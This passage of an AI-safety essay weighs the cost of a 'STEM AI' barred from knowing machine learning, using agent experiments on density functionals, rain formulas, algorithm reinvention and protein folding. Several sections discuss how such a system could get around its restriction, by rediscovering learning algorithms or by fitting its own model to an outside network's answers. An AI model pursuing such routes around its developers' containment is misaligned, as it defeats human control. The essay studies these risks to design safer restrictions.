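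Agents have also designed functionals for DFT. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (Duston, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed a change to the formula of ωB97M-V and wrote it as code. A program then fitted the formula's constants to one set of known reaction energies and scored it on another. Before the next attempt, the model summarized what had worked. After some 400 rounds, the best functional had an error about 9% lower than ωB97M-V's, but it had 50 fitted parameters and its results depended too much on the calculation grid. The best one to pass all the checks was 5.9% better than ωB97M-V. An older search that changed formulas more or less at random, without a language model, had already achieved a 7.4% improvement.

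Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation*, got further with a similar method. Their agents found O159, a 13-parameter functional. Its main new feature is that it weakens the correlation between electrons of the same spin at intermediate densities. On held-out reactions, its error was 11.7% below that of ωB97M-V. On 36 data sets from a separate benchmark, however, the two were practically equal, with average scores of 1.139 and 1.144 (lower is better). Chemists would therefore probably see a gain smaller than 11.7% on new problems.

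Results for weather models are less encouraging. Lamb asked ten language models to invent formulas for rain formation and gave them automatic feedback over four rounds. Of the 100 resulting formulas, 19 beat the best published one, but only two, both from Claude Opus 5.5, beat it after Lamb retuned its constants. Lamb compared the formulas with a detailed simulation of droplets rather than real clouds, and a formula that does well in isolation may do badly inside a full weather model.

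So where the classical methods were already good, the agents' gains were around 10% or less. Gains of that size could offset much of the loss in weather forecasting, if agents could achieve them for whole forecasts. They would offset little of the loss in protein structure prediction, where the older methods would have to roughly double their score to close the gap.

None of these experiments tested an agent that was ignorant of machine learning. The agents were general-purpose language models, and in two of the three fields they used machine-learning tools that a restricted system must not know. Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani fitted their constants by automatic differentiation, the technique researchers use to find the slope of the error when they train a neural network. Lamb required formulas written in JAX, a programming library widely used in machine learning. Fitting a few constants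 is a short step from training a network, so a restricted system with this skill would lose less performance, but the argument that it cannot build more capable AI would be weaker. Only purely algorithmic improvements, such as those to SAT solvers, largely avoid this trade-off, and even they require a system that is very good at programming.

### Rediscovering machine learning

If a restricted system rediscovered statistical learning, it could recover some of what it had given up, but the restriction would no longer serve its purpose. MIRI raised this worry about a medical AI. A recent experiment gives some idea of how hard such rediscovery is for current models.

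Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, further trained three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights to suppress their knowledge of one of 20 classic algorithms at a time, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a road network. They then gave each model a programming problem that only an efficient algorithm could solve within the time limit. The model could run code, submit solutions and receive criticism of its failures.

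Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the three models. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with lower difficulty ratings but none of the six with higher ones. A brief hint about the general approach let each model recover three more algorithms, and step-by-step hints let two of the three models recover all 20 at least once.

The suppression may have left traces of the original knowledge, so Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as an approximate upper limit on what these models could invent. The models were small, though, and a system able to do important science would be far stronger. None of the 20 algorithms was a learning algorithm, but the basic rule for training a network fits in one sentence, which suggests that it would be among the easier ones to reinvent.

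Hints about machine learning are a particular problem for a system that reads science. A modern biology paper may mention in passing that a network trained on known structures predicted a protein's shape, which already hints at the general approach. MIRI's plan to translate papers into a special-purpose language would have to remove every such remark.

Knowing the idea is far from enough to build AlphaFold. In one of Lamb's tests, an agent tried to rebuild SuperdropNet, a published network for rain formation, from the original paper and data. With about seven hours of an expert's active help, the agent reproduced the network's design but not its reported accuracy over long forecasts, mainly because of difficulties with the training procedure. The developers of a restricted system could therefore become unable to rely on its ignorance well before the system regained much of the lost accuracy.

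### Networks that people supply

People could also run the networks on the system's behalf. For example, the system could send a protein sequence to an outside service and receive a structure. It would then give up almost none of the capability of existing networks, and people could also do the retraining that a training ban forbids the system to do.

A service of this kind is safer than giving the system the network itself. The agents in *AgentFold* worked from ESMFold's code, and a system that holds such code has a worked example of how to build a network. With an outside service, the system sees only its queries and the answers. But a system that receives an accurate structure within minutes can infer that some fast method exists, and with enough answers it could fit a model of its own to them. The developers could limit the number of queries, which would reveal less but make the service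 somewhat less useful.

The system would also have trouble knowing when to trust a network's answers. Co-folding networks do worse on drug molecules unlike those in their training data, and AI weather models have underestimated record heat. A scientist who knows how these networks learn expects such failures. A system without that knowledge would have to rely on the network's confidence score, or on warnings that people attach to each answer. These warnings need not mention training. The service could, for example, report how closely a complex resembles any that laboratories have already measured.

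The restricted system would probably be a neural network itself, so its developers might train it directly to predict protein structures. It would then do this without knowing how, as people recognise faces without knowing any neuroscience. This approach is closest to what Hubinger described, since STEM AI is a model trained on scientific problems. It would reduce the loss in performance without teaching the system anything about machine learning. The developers would still have to know in advance which abilities the system would need and collect data for each.

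### Protein folding as the payoff

Protein folding is the strongest evidence that the restriction would give up a lot. It is one of Hubinger's two examples of the great benefits that a science-only AI could bring, and deep learning's lead over other methods is clearest there. He adds that such benefits might give the developers a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let them invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. A system that could not use or build neural networks would have been poorly suited to winning that advantage, at least if it had relied on the other published methods for protein folding.

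Letting a restricted system use finished networks removes the loss but also much of the benefit, because people already have AlphaFold 2's predictions without it. The benefit would have to come from unsolved problems, and for those, today's performance gaps are only a guide to where the loss would occur. Deep learning had little advantage on RNA, where measured structures are scarce, so a restricted system might do nearly as well there as an unrestricted one. The loss would be greatest on a problem that resembles protein folding in 2016, with a large archive of measurements, physics-based methods that had stopped improving, and no network yet good enough to use. People could still build that network themselves, as DeepMind did for proteins, but noticing the opportunity and doing the work would take time that an unrestricted system might have saved them.
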